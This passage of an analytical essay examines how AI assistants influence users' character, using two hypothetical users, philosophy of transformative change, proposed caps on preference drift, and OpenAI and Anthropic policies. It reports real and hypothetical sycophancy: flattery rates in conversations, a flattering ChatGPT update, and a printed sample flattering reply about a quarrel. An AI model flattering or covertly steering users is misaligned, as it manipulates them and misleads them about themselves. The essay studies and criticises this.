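Ruth has become worse by this standard, whether or not she approves of the change, because she has less humility and finds it harder to see a quarrel from the other side. Leuenberger (2026), in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, explains how a user might fail to notice such a change. People learn what they are like partly from how others react to them. Someone who is cruel to a friend will usually meet with anger or resistance, but an agreeable AI companion may carry on as if nothing had happened. Leuenberger adds that a companion that doesn't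 judge them can also help people talk about embarrassing experiences, notice their own inconsistencies and explore parts of themselves they would otherwise hide.

The obvious objection to judging people by their virtues is that someone has to decide what counts as a virtue. Patience can become letting people take advantage of you. If a volunteer is padding his expenses and Martin calmly pays every claim, he may have become worse at his job without becoming a better person. Ruth's friends call her self-righteous, but if she used to apologise for everything, part of the change may be healthy self-respect. A developer in another country who has heard only Ruth's side would struggle to tell self-respect from self-righteousness.

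Vallor's defenders could reply that people agree about more than this suggests. Few moral traditions praise cruelty or the inability to admit a mistake, and a developer who tries to reduce flattery has already made a judgement about good character. But agreement can reflect shared prejudice. Many societies have praised wives for being patient with violent husbands, and an assistant trained on that consensus would have encouraged the wrong virtue. The virtue view gives a clear reason to worry about Ruth, but a company would need more than that to have the authority to correct her.

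### Judging a change before or after it happens

Before the change, Ruth would have disliked the person she became, but she now pities the person she was. Carroll and colleagues found the same conflict between earlier and later values when they tried to choose an objective for AI systems, and philosophers had struggled with it long before.

L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about experiences that teach people something they couldn't have learned in any other way and change what they care about most. Her best-known example is having a first child. People without children can't fully know what it will be like to love their own child, and having one may change the preferences they would use to judge the decision. They therefore can't make the choice simply by predicting how much they would enjoy each outcome. Paul suggests they can instead base it on whether they want to discover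 who they would become.

Martin's change is less dramatic, since he had been patient on good days and knew roughly what he was asking for. Paul's suggestion is attractive when people can decide to find out what an experience is like, as prospective parents can, but Ruth never had the chance to decide whether to find out what self-righteousness was like.

Richard Pettigrew argues in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) that someone facing a choice should take a weighted average of how much their past, present and future selves would value each possible life. The table gives invented scores out of 10 for the lives that Martin and Ruth might lead.

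| Possible life | Past self | Present self | Future self |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Martin becomes more patient | 6 | 9 | 9 |
| Martin stays as he was | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Ruth becomes self-righteous | 4 | 3 | 9 |
| Ruth stays as she was | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Martin should choose patience whatever the weights, because all three of his selves prefer it. For Ruth, the answer depends on the weights. If her past, present and future selves count for 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, becoming self-righteous scores 0.8 + 0.9 + 4.5 = 6.2, which is less than the 7 for staying as she was. If they count for 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, it scores 0.4 + 0.6 + 6.3 = 7.3, which is more than 7.

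Pettigrew's method is meant for people making their own choices. It becomes troubling if a company uses it to justify changing them, because the company could create the future self whose satisfaction then counts in favour of the change. If Ruth is 40 and lives to 85, that changed self could also exist for decades. The calculation doesn't settle whether a self that someone else produced without permission should count as much as one that a person grew into. Answering that requires an account of legitimate change, such as Ammann's.

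Agnes Callard's *Aspiration* (2018) explains how a person can reasonably work towards values they don't yet have. A student might take a music class because she suspects that classical music is worth loving, although it still bores her. She can't give a music lover's reasons, but she has a partial sense of what she is missing, and she expects her reasons to improve as she learns. Callard calls reasons like hers *proleptic*, meaning that they anticipate a value the person doesn't yet fully grasp.

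This fits Martin well. He may have begun by wanting fewer complaints from volunteers, with only a vague idea that there was more to patience than that. After months of asking what they were trying to do, he may have come to care about them. The assistant gave him exercises, but he made the effort to see the volunteers differently. Ruth had no such aim, and she would not have tried to acquire her new character if someone had described it to her beforehand.

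Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) gives a reason to distrust some of the satisfaction people feel after a change. The title comes from the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they were sour. Elster calls this *adaptive preference formation*, an unconscious process in which people stop wanting what they can't have. He contrasts it with deliberately changing one's desires, as a Stoic might by learning to do without luxury.

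Ruth's friend stopped answering her messages. Deciding that the friend was never worth the trouble is less painful than wanting a friendship that seems to be over. By agreeing with her, the assistant may have helped Ruth reach that conclusion without noticing why it was so welcome. If her friend rings tomorrow to suggest lunch and Ruth's contempt disappears at once, the contempt probably came from losing the friendship and not from any insight into the friend.

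Elster's idea can also give us reason to doubt Martin's patience. Suppose the charity refuses to simplify its expense forms, and he becomes patient because he has given up hope of improving anything. His calm would then resemble the fox's indifference to the grapes. It would be a better sign if he still argued for simpler forms while being kind to the people who made mistakes on them.

### One system and millions of users

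Teachers, friends and books also shape people's characters, often without their permission. A teacher may make a shy child more confident, and a novel may make its reader ashamed of a prejudice. If such influence were wrong in itself, almost all upbringing would be wrong. This is a strong argument against the view that an assistant should have no effect on character. But an assistant used by millions of people differs from a teacher in several ways, some of which matter morally.

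An assistant's influence on character can affect diversity among its users. Suppose 1,000 tutors have equal numbers of pupils, and each tutor makes their pupils more or less self-righteous by 0.2 standard deviations, with equal probability. These changes largely cancel out, so the average across all pupils typically moves by only 0.2/√1000, or about 0.006 standard deviations. If one assistant makes everyone more self-righteous by 0.2 standard deviations, the average moves by the full 0.2. Assuming self-righteousness is normally distributed, the share of people more than two standard deviations above the old average then rises from 2.3% to 3.6%, or about 1.3 million more very self-righteous people among 100 million users. With the tutors, the share would rise to only about 2.5%.

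A personalised assistant could make people's dispositions more similar while their opinions stay diverse. If it agrees with everybody, it may strengthen a vegetarian's convictions and a hunter's love of hunting, but both might become equally unwilling to listen to each other. A survey of opinions could miss this change.

The model by Tomašev and colleagues includes a related danger, which they call a *trust trap*. The simulated people use an assistant more when its record matches their own values, even if those values no longer suit their circumstances. A user can therefore keep trusting an assistant while the values of both become less suited to the user's circumstances. A friend is more likely to disagree at some point, if only because the friend has different experiences.

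Power is also less equal than in most friendships. A developer can test two versions of a reply on a million people and keep the one that brings more of them back. Ruth can't inspect that test or run one of her own. Leuenberger points out that a company owns a user's AI "friend" and can change it or shut it down at any time. When updates to Replika, a companion app that passed 40 million users in 2025, changed its chatbots' personalities, many users were upset, and some described the experience as heartbreaking.

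P. F. Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment* draws a distinction that helps to explain what is disturbing about this kind of power. We normally treat other adults as people we can argue with, resent or forgive. We can also take an *objective attitude* towards someone, seeing them as a problem for "management, treatment, and control". Strawson was writing about moral responsibility, but a developer who adjusts Ruth's assistant until she uses it more is managing her in this sense, even though she is an ordinary adult who could have responded to an argument.

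Strawson thinks parents have to combine both attitudes, because young children can't yet take full part in adult relationships. Parents should move steadily towards treating the child as an adult. Good teachers do something similar when they help pupils manage without them. We can judge Martin's assistant in the same way. If he still needs the Friday questions after five years, it has probably taught him less than it seemed to.

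The developer's commercial motive also matters, but it doesn't automatically make the influence wrong. Publishers sell books, piano teachers charge for lessons, and a friend may give bad advice because he doesn't want you to move away. People usually know about such motives and can allow for them. Susser and colleagues make a similar point about frightening pictures on cigarette packets, since most smokers understand why the pictures are there and roughly how they work. If Ruth assumes the assistant's verdict on her quarrel is impartial, when training favoured replies that users liked, she can't allow for the motive properly.

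These differences don't all count against AI. Some teachers humiliate their pupils, and some friends hold grudges. An assistant can also help people who have nobody to ask, and it might introduce Ruth to views that none of her friends hold. Newspapers, churches and school systems influenced millions of people long before chatbots, and societies responded with rival newspapers, freedom of religion and public control of schools. Unlike those institutions, one company's chatbot can adapt its replies to each of millions of people in private, where rivals and friends are unlikely to see them.

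### What each view says about Martin and Ruth

| View | Martin, who asked to become patient | Ruth, who became self-righteous |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave values alone | Acceptable only if his request counts as permission | Wrong, although no reply could have been fully neutral |
| Ask whether the person approves | Acceptable | Acceptable if her present approval is enough, but doubtful if it depends on not knowing how she changed |
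| Ask how the change came about | Acceptable, because he understood the process and could stop it | Objectionable, though much less so than brainwashing |
| Ask whether the person became better | Good, unless he has become submissive | Bad, unless she has mainly gained self-respect |

The views conflict more sharply if we change the cases. Suppose the developer decided that Ruth was too quick to blame people, and the assistant secretly steered her towards patience. She is now kinder and glad of it, so the change would pass a simple test of approval and she would seem better by the standards of virtue. Susser and colleagues would still object, as they did to the friends who planted the articles about calories. Now suppose Martin openly asks for help to stop feeling guilty when he shouts at volunteers, and it works. He chose, understood and approves of the change, but he has become worse and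 the volunteers will suffer for it.

In the first of these cases the person wronged is Ruth, and in the second it is mostly other people. No single test identifies both wrongs. How a change came about is the best guide to whether an assistant has wronged its user, because the influence itself may have produced the user's approval, and a company has no special authority on virtue. But the user's character also affects the people who have to live and work with them, and the user's consent can't settle whether a change is fair to those people.

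## How an assistant should handle its influence on users

The assistant has to reply when Ruth asks about her friend again tonight, even though philosophers may never agree on when influence is legitimate. Its developer needs a general policy. The developer could keep the assistant's influence as small as possible, set a limit on it, have the assistant help only with changes that users ask for, or let it act as a mentor with views of its own.

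### Keeping influence to a minimum

The best argument for minimal influence is that developers make mistakes. An assistant usually hears only one side of a quarrel, and a developer with a poor idea of friendship would spread it to millions of people through the assistant. If the assistant stays out of questions about Ruth's character, it can't do much damage there.

But no reply about a quarrel is completely neutral, so the developer still has to decide what "minimal" means. One modest-looking option is for the assistant to stick to the values a user has already shown. Tomašev and colleagues tested this by running their model of value lock-in with 1,000 simulated people. They scored welfare by how well people's values, and the assistants' records of those values, suited the changing circumstances. The more strongly the assistants pulled people towards their recorded values, the lower people's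 welfare was at the end.

In a simulation of a sudden, extreme change in circumstances, people whose assistants pulled weakly (a strength of 0.1) soon adapted. Those whose assistants pulled strongly (0.5) remained poorly adapted but kept using their assistants heavily.

Flattery could make this worse by hiding the mismatch between a person and their assistant. In the model, the chance that someone uses the assistant is

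exp(−γ(1 − s)d²)

where d is the distance between the person's values and the assistant's record, γ is how much the person minds a mismatch, and s is how far sycophancy conceals it. If γ is 5 and d is 0.5, an honest assistant gets used 29% of the time. With s at 0.8, the figure is 78%, although the record fits the person no better.

These results are evidence against anchoring an assistant to a person's past, but not against keeping its influence small, because the weakest pull worked best. Tomašev and colleagues add that such an anchor could protect people when society changes for the worse, for example when it begins to abandon human rights.

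One suggestion is to relax the pull when a person's values no longer suit their life, and to update the record faster at the same time so that the old record doesn't pull them back later. A real assistant would find this hard because it can't observe which values would suit Ruth's life. It could at least avoid treating what she wrote last year as a description of who she is.

### Setting a limit on change

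*Constructive Alignment* starts from the view that assistants will inevitably change people's preferences, and proposes a cap on how much. Developers would estimate a person's average expected preferences at each point in time, once with the assistant and once under a baseline policy. The distance between the two is Δₜ, and the cap has two parts:

Δₜ ≤ δ at every step

Δ₀ + Δ₁ + … + Δ_T ≤ B

Here δ is the largest distance allowed at any one step, and B is a budget for the whole period.

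The paper leaves the choice of distance open and mentions several, including the sum of the absolute differences. *Total variation distance* is half that sum, which makes it easy to interpret. Suppose that after a year with the assistant Ruth would like to spend 0.5 of her free time running, 0.3 with friends and 0.2 reading. Under the baseline, the shares would have been 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The distance is

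½(|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.3 − 0.4| + |0.2 − 0.2|) = 0.1

In other words, a tenth of her free time would have to move from running to friends to make the two match.

The result depends on the baseline. The table compares the same Ruth, at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, with three invented ones.

| Baseline | Running | Friends | Reading | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ruth as she was a year ago | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |
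| Ruth after a year without an assistant | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Ruth after a year with a wise human adviser | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

If δ is 0.2, the assistant stays within this limit under the first two baselines and exceeds it under the third. Under the first baseline, which compares Ruth with her past self, she hasn't changed at all. But she would have grown closer to her friends without the assistant, so this baseline would hide an influence most people would want to know about.

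The developer can't determine which row to use by measurement. Choosing life without an assistant as the baseline treats the influence of Ruth's friends, employer and social media feeds as an acceptable standard, while choosing the adviser requires the developer to decide what good advice would have done for her. *Constructive Alignment* suggests minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. It also acknowledges that a no-intervention baseline fails people who are already heading towards addiction or violence, since helping them means moving them away from that baseline.

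The limit δ caps the size of the gap, although the paper presents it as a cap on the speed of change. With δ at 0.1, an assistant could move Ruth by 0.1 in the first month but never by 0.2, even over ten years. To limit speed, developers would have to cap how much the gap grows each month.

The budget counts a lasting change again every month. Suppose the gap grows by 0.02 a month until it reaches 0.1 in the fifth month, then stays there. After a year the total is 0.02 + 0.04 + 0.06 + 0.08 + 8 × 0.1 = 1.0. If B is 1.0, the total would exceed the limit in the thirteenth month, even though nothing more had changed. If Martin's patience lasted, it would eventually exceed any fixed budget.

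A cap can still reveal a drift that nobody intended and no user complains about. Developers could estimate such a drift by comparing randomly assigned groups, though opposite changes in different users might cancel out in the averages. The cap's main failure is that it treats Martin's patience and Ruth's self-righteousness alike if the two changes are the same size. The paper adds other constraints that might separate them. For instance, an assistant should not increase the factual errors behind someone's preferences, as it would if it convinced Ruth that a hurt friend was plotting against her. The paper does not test any of these proposals.

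### Helping with changes people ask for

Martin's case is the best argument for this policy. He knew what he wanted, understood the exercises and could end them. A developer wouldn't need a theory of good character to help him, or have to stop helping once his patience reached a set level. The assistant could also ask him every few months whether he still wanted the Friday questions, so that they didn't continue only because he had once asked for them.

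The policy's main failure is that it misses most influence. Ruth asked about a birthday, a neighbour and a trustee. She never asked to become surer of herself, and any such change was the combined effect of the replies. If flattering replies have taught her to ask for reassurance, giving her more of it serves a wish the assistant helped to create. Granting some sincere requests would also harm other people, as when Martin asks for help to stop feeling guilty about shouting at volunteers.

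### Acting as a mentor

A mentor or her sister could tell Ruth that this was the third time in a month that she had judged herself blameless in a quarrel, and Ruth could benefit from hearing it even though she hadn't asked. If the assistant gives its reasons openly, she can also argue with them, which she can't do with a bias that nobody mentions.

However, one mentor for millions of people could make them more alike. Tomašev and colleagues extended their model so that a developer pulled every user towards one set of values. Separate communities became less distinct, even when their members had little social influence on one another. The mentor might also be wrong about Ruth, and she would find this much harder to notice if its views quietly shaped every reply.

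These problems suggest combining the approaches. The best default is to help users make the changes they ask for, because they choose the direction. The assistant should give its own view, and say that it is one, when someone asks for a judgement or seems about to hurt somebody. A cap on influence works better as a trigger for investigation than as a strict limit. If randomly assigned groups of users come to differ, the developer should find out why before deciding whether the change is a problem.

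### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company's models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which OpenAI published on 29 October 2026, announces a version built around five values, including human agency and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

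The previous year's version, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), differed slightly in that it aimed to maximise users' autonomy and their ability to use the assistant as they wished. An assistant that writes all of Ruth's difficult messages respects her freedom to use it that way, but it may not help her get better at writing them herself.

In a new passage of its Model Spec, OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" and also against one that privately decides what a person really wants (quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, 2026). Its example is an angry email that the user might later regret. The model can point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

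OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) lists avoiding sycophancy among the model's defaults, which users or developers can override. It also describes a commitment to optimise replies for the user's benefit and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site", though someone still has to decide which time is beneficial. An August update, described in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, a user who asks how to answer a friend "who is punishing me" assumes the friend is punishing them, which may not be true.

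Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in January 2026. It says Claude should not flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, for example, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve. When people turn to Claude for emotional support, it should provide that support and also show that it cares about their having other sources. Under the constitution, Claude should weigh people's long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic, and respect their right to make decisions about their own lives. As a test for manipulation, the constitution says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing.

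Both companies mix the policies. OpenAI's document leans more towards serving the user's own aims, with warnings along the way, while Anthropic's leans more towards mentoring, since it relies heavily on Claude's character and judgement. Mowshowitz thinks the October revision widened this difference, and regrets that OpenAI cut back passages about curiosity and loving humanity as if they were matters of style. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what the model should do when the values conflict. Ruth's question raises such a conflict, because honesty may require the assistant to disagree with her, while respect for her agency means leaving the final judgement to her.

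### Whether the models comply

Published rules help somewhat even when models break them, because outsiders can tell a mistake from a deliberate choice. *SpecEval* (2025) gives the example of the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025, which contradicted OpenAI's specification. The study also used AI models to judge whether 16 models from six developers followed more than 100 of the developers' published statements, and found gaps in compliance of up to 20%.

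OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its models did not yet fully follow the Model Spec. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) released test scenarios for measuring how well the models follow it. OpenAI interprets the results as showing that its models have broadly improved over time, but adds that older models score slightly lower partly because the tests apply newer rules.

The most relevant figures for Claude come from Anthropic's own study of personal guidance, which sampled conversations from March and April 2026. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, Anthropic reports sycophantic behaviour in 25% of conversations about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality, the two subjects where it was unusually common. Claude's constitution was already public by then, but its rule against flattery had not eliminated flattery from conversations like Ruth's.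 The figures don't show that the constitution had no effect, because the models may have finished much of their training before it appeared.

More recently, OpenAI made GPT-6 less flattering in ChatGPT for signed-out users and those on the Free and Go plans, according to a 29 October notice reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). The main GPT-6 model on the Plus and Pro plans did not change. If OpenAI had chosen at random who got the new version and measured more than approval, it could have learned a good deal about how flattery affects people.

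Alan Chan, in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, argues that developers should report both how they get models to follow their specifications and how far they succeed. To cover influence on character, developers would also need to report how users change. The tests above grade only replies, so a model could pass all of them while its users slowly stopped asking their friends for advice.

### A tool for looking back

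In July 2026 Anthropic released a test version of a feature that shows people how they use Claude. The feature summarizes a person's topics, tasks and times of use over one, three, six or twelve months (Anthropic, *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude*, 2026). It occasionally asks reflective questions, such as which task the user would like to keep doing themselves even though Claude would be quicker. Users can also set quiet hours or break reminders, and can dismiss both.

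This fits the policy of helping with changes people ask for, because users decide whether their habits need to change. It could show Ruth that she opens Claude every night at eleven, which she may not have noticed. Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) calls it odd that people would consult Claude about when not to use it. A user who relies on Claude too much might also accept its view of when to stop using it.

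The feature has other limits. According to its help page, Anthropic produces the summary only when a user opens the right settings page, so the people who most need it may never see it. Sensitive or distressing topics never lead the summary and never appear with counts or percentages. This protects people from an upsetting surprise, but it could keep Ruth from learning that she had asked about her friend 40 times. Anthropic's announcement doesn't report whether the feature changes how people use Claude. A trial could test this by randomly varying who receives the questions and recording how often each group turns to other people.

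### Older rules and a legal ban

In *Toward an Ethics of Persuasive Technology* (1999), Daniel Berdichevsky and Erik Neuenschwander proposed eight rules for designers of persuasive technology, long before today's chatbots. Designers' motives and intended outcomes must be acceptable by the standards of ordinary persuasion, and designers are responsible for every reasonably predictable outcome. They must respect users' privacy as much as their own, and take special care when a product passes personal information to others. They must not misinform people, and they should disclose their motives, methods and aims unless this would seriously undermine an otherwise ethical goal. The last rule, which Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander call their golden rule, is that designers should never persuade people of something they wouldn't consent to be persuaded of themselves.

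The rule about predictable outcomes is the most useful one for AI assistants. Since the published experiments on sycophancy, developers can foresee that an assistant might make users self-righteous, even if they don't intend it to. The exception to disclosure is more worrying, because it might permit a developer to steer Ruth secretly towards patience. The golden rule also depends on the designers' own preferences. An engineer who enjoys blunt criticism might consent to a style that demoralizes someone else.

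The law covers much less. Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique is meant to materially distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have taken, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation.

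A chatbot that tricks a lonely pensioner into handing over his savings could well meet these conditions. Telling Ruth she was right about a birthday almost certainly doesn't, even if she loses a friend over it. Lawyers could also dispute whether flattery that emerged from training is "purposefully" manipulative. Most influence on character is too gradual for this ban to cover, so developers decide how to handle it.

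### Choices within a conversation

*Constructive Alignment* separates what an assistant does from how it interacts with users, which includes how it presents information, frames options and asks for input. Developers can change how the assistant interacts with Ruth without deciding what kind of person she should be. The evidence so far suggests five choices, though only some have had anything close to a direct test.

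| Choice | Tested? | Closest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comment on the work and not the person | Partly | Older feedback studies, compared with one another |
| Show progress since the last attempt | Partly | The same studies, but experiments on tracking found a cost |
| Ask for the user's own view first | Yes, for factual decisions | A randomised experiment on following wrong advice |
| Say when a value judgement is being made | Not directly | Mixed results from warnings about errors and bias |
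| Fade prompts over time | Not directly | Trials that withdrew help or feedback all at once |

Kluger and DeNisi's comparisons support the first two choices, but the studies they compared differed in other ways, and none concerned a quarrel. "This paragraph doesn't mention her birthday" is probably more useful than "You're so thoughtful" because it gives Ruth something to fix. Showing progress makes most sense when she wants to get better at something. Etkin's experiments are a reason not to report progress on everything, so an assistant could avoid tracking Ruth's evening run for her unless she asks.

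Asking users for their own view before giving the assistant's has the best direct evidence. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues had people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Some people had to make their own choice before seeing the AI's. Others had to wait for its suggestion or click to see it. These designs made people less likely to follow bad advice than simply showing them the suggestion with an explanation. The designs helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than those who don't. However, the study used choices that could be measured as right or wrong, which usually isn't possible for a judgment about a friendship.

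Questions alone may not be enough, since the students who received only questions in Alsaiari and colleagues' trial revised their drafts least often. So the assistant should ask for Ruth's view and then give her something specific to work with.

For now, the main reason to label value judgements is honesty, because the effects of labelling have not been tested. A general warning about bias did not protect people from the influence of a slanted writing assistant. A label on a specific sentence might work better, because it marks exactly which claim rests on an opinion and is open to disagreement.

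Fading a prompt means giving less help as the person learns to manage alone. The assistant might offer Ruth three questions to check before she sends a message, ask her a week later which ones she remembers, and after a month wait for her to raise them. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a large experiment with Turkish secondary school students, shows why this could matter. Students who had practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 17% worse in an exam without it than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. The experiment withdrew both versions abruptly, so it supports leaving work for the learner but doesn't test gradual fading.

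### A reply about a quarrel, rewritten

Suppose Ruth pastes in a message to her friend and asks whether she has anything to apologise for. A sycophantic reply might read:

> You're clearly a caring person, and a real friend would understand that people forget things. You have nothing to apologise for. Your message is perfect, and I'd send it. If she still doesn't answer, that tells you everything about her.

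A better assistant could begin with a short question: "What do you think the day was like for her?" Suppose Ruth answers that her friend had recently moved house and probably spent the evening alone. The assistant could then write:

> It hurts when someone stops answering. I've only heard your side, and I don't know why she has gone quiet. Your message explains why you forgot, but it doesn't mention what you just told me about her evening. It's clearer than Monday's draft, which blamed her for not reminding you. Whether you owe her an apology is a value judgement. I think an honest mistake that hurts someone still calls for a short one, but you may see friendship differently. Last week we had three questions to check before you send something difficult. Which matters most here?

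In the new reply, the assistant acknowledges Ruth's feelings without judging her character. It criticises only the message, and the comparison with Monday shows her how her writing has changed. Because the assistant asked first, Ruth supplied the missing point of view herself, and so practised imagining her friend's evening instead of reading about it. The assistant still gives its opinion and labels it as one. The last question gives Ruth less help than before, because she has to recall the checks the assistant listed a week earlier.

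The assistant also leaves her to write the sentence about her friend's evening. If she asks for a full draft, it should probably write one, but it could offer to comment on hers first. Nobody has tested this reply, and its length alone might put some people off. A developer should compare it with simpler ones before assuming that every part helps.

### What candour costs

Users may prefer the first reply, as most people in the earlier experiments preferred a sycophantic chatbot. People in Buçinca's experiment also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from bad advice. So a developer who judges candour by users' approval will tend to remove it.

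Competition adds to the problem because users may leave a candid assistant for a rival. Suppose a flattering assistant lowers its users' willingness to apologise by 0.20 standard deviations, and a candid version lowers it by only 0.10. If 30% of users leave for a rival that lowers it by r, the average reduction across all users is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × r. This is smaller than 0.20 unless r is above about 0.43, more than twice the original assistant's effect. These numbers are invented, but the example suggests that losing some users is a weaker excuse for flattery than it may seem, though it remains a strong commercial reason.

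Candour can also be paternalistic. A man who wants a quick birthday card doesn't need questions about his feelings. Someone whose mother has just died may want comfort, and asking what they could have done differently would be cruel. Mowshowitz summarises OpenAI's approach as warning people and then letting them make their own mistakes. The assistant can raise a concern once, clearly, and then help anyway if doing so poses no serious danger to anyone.

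The greatest danger is applying a good habit to the wrong case. If a woman asks whether she should apologise for making her partner angry, encouraging her to imagine his point of view could be harmful, because he may be violent and she may already spend much of her time trying to predict his moods. The assistant should first find out whether she is safe. It also shouldn't assume that apologising is the generous choice, since advice that would help Ruth could keep this woman in a dangerous relationship.

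Letting users choose how the assistant responds reduces some of these drawbacks. Ruth could turn off reflective questions for funding forms and keep them for messages to friends. She could also ask for a gentler tone, or for no opinion. An honest assistant could agree to all of this and still decline to tell her that her friend is in the wrong when it can't know that.
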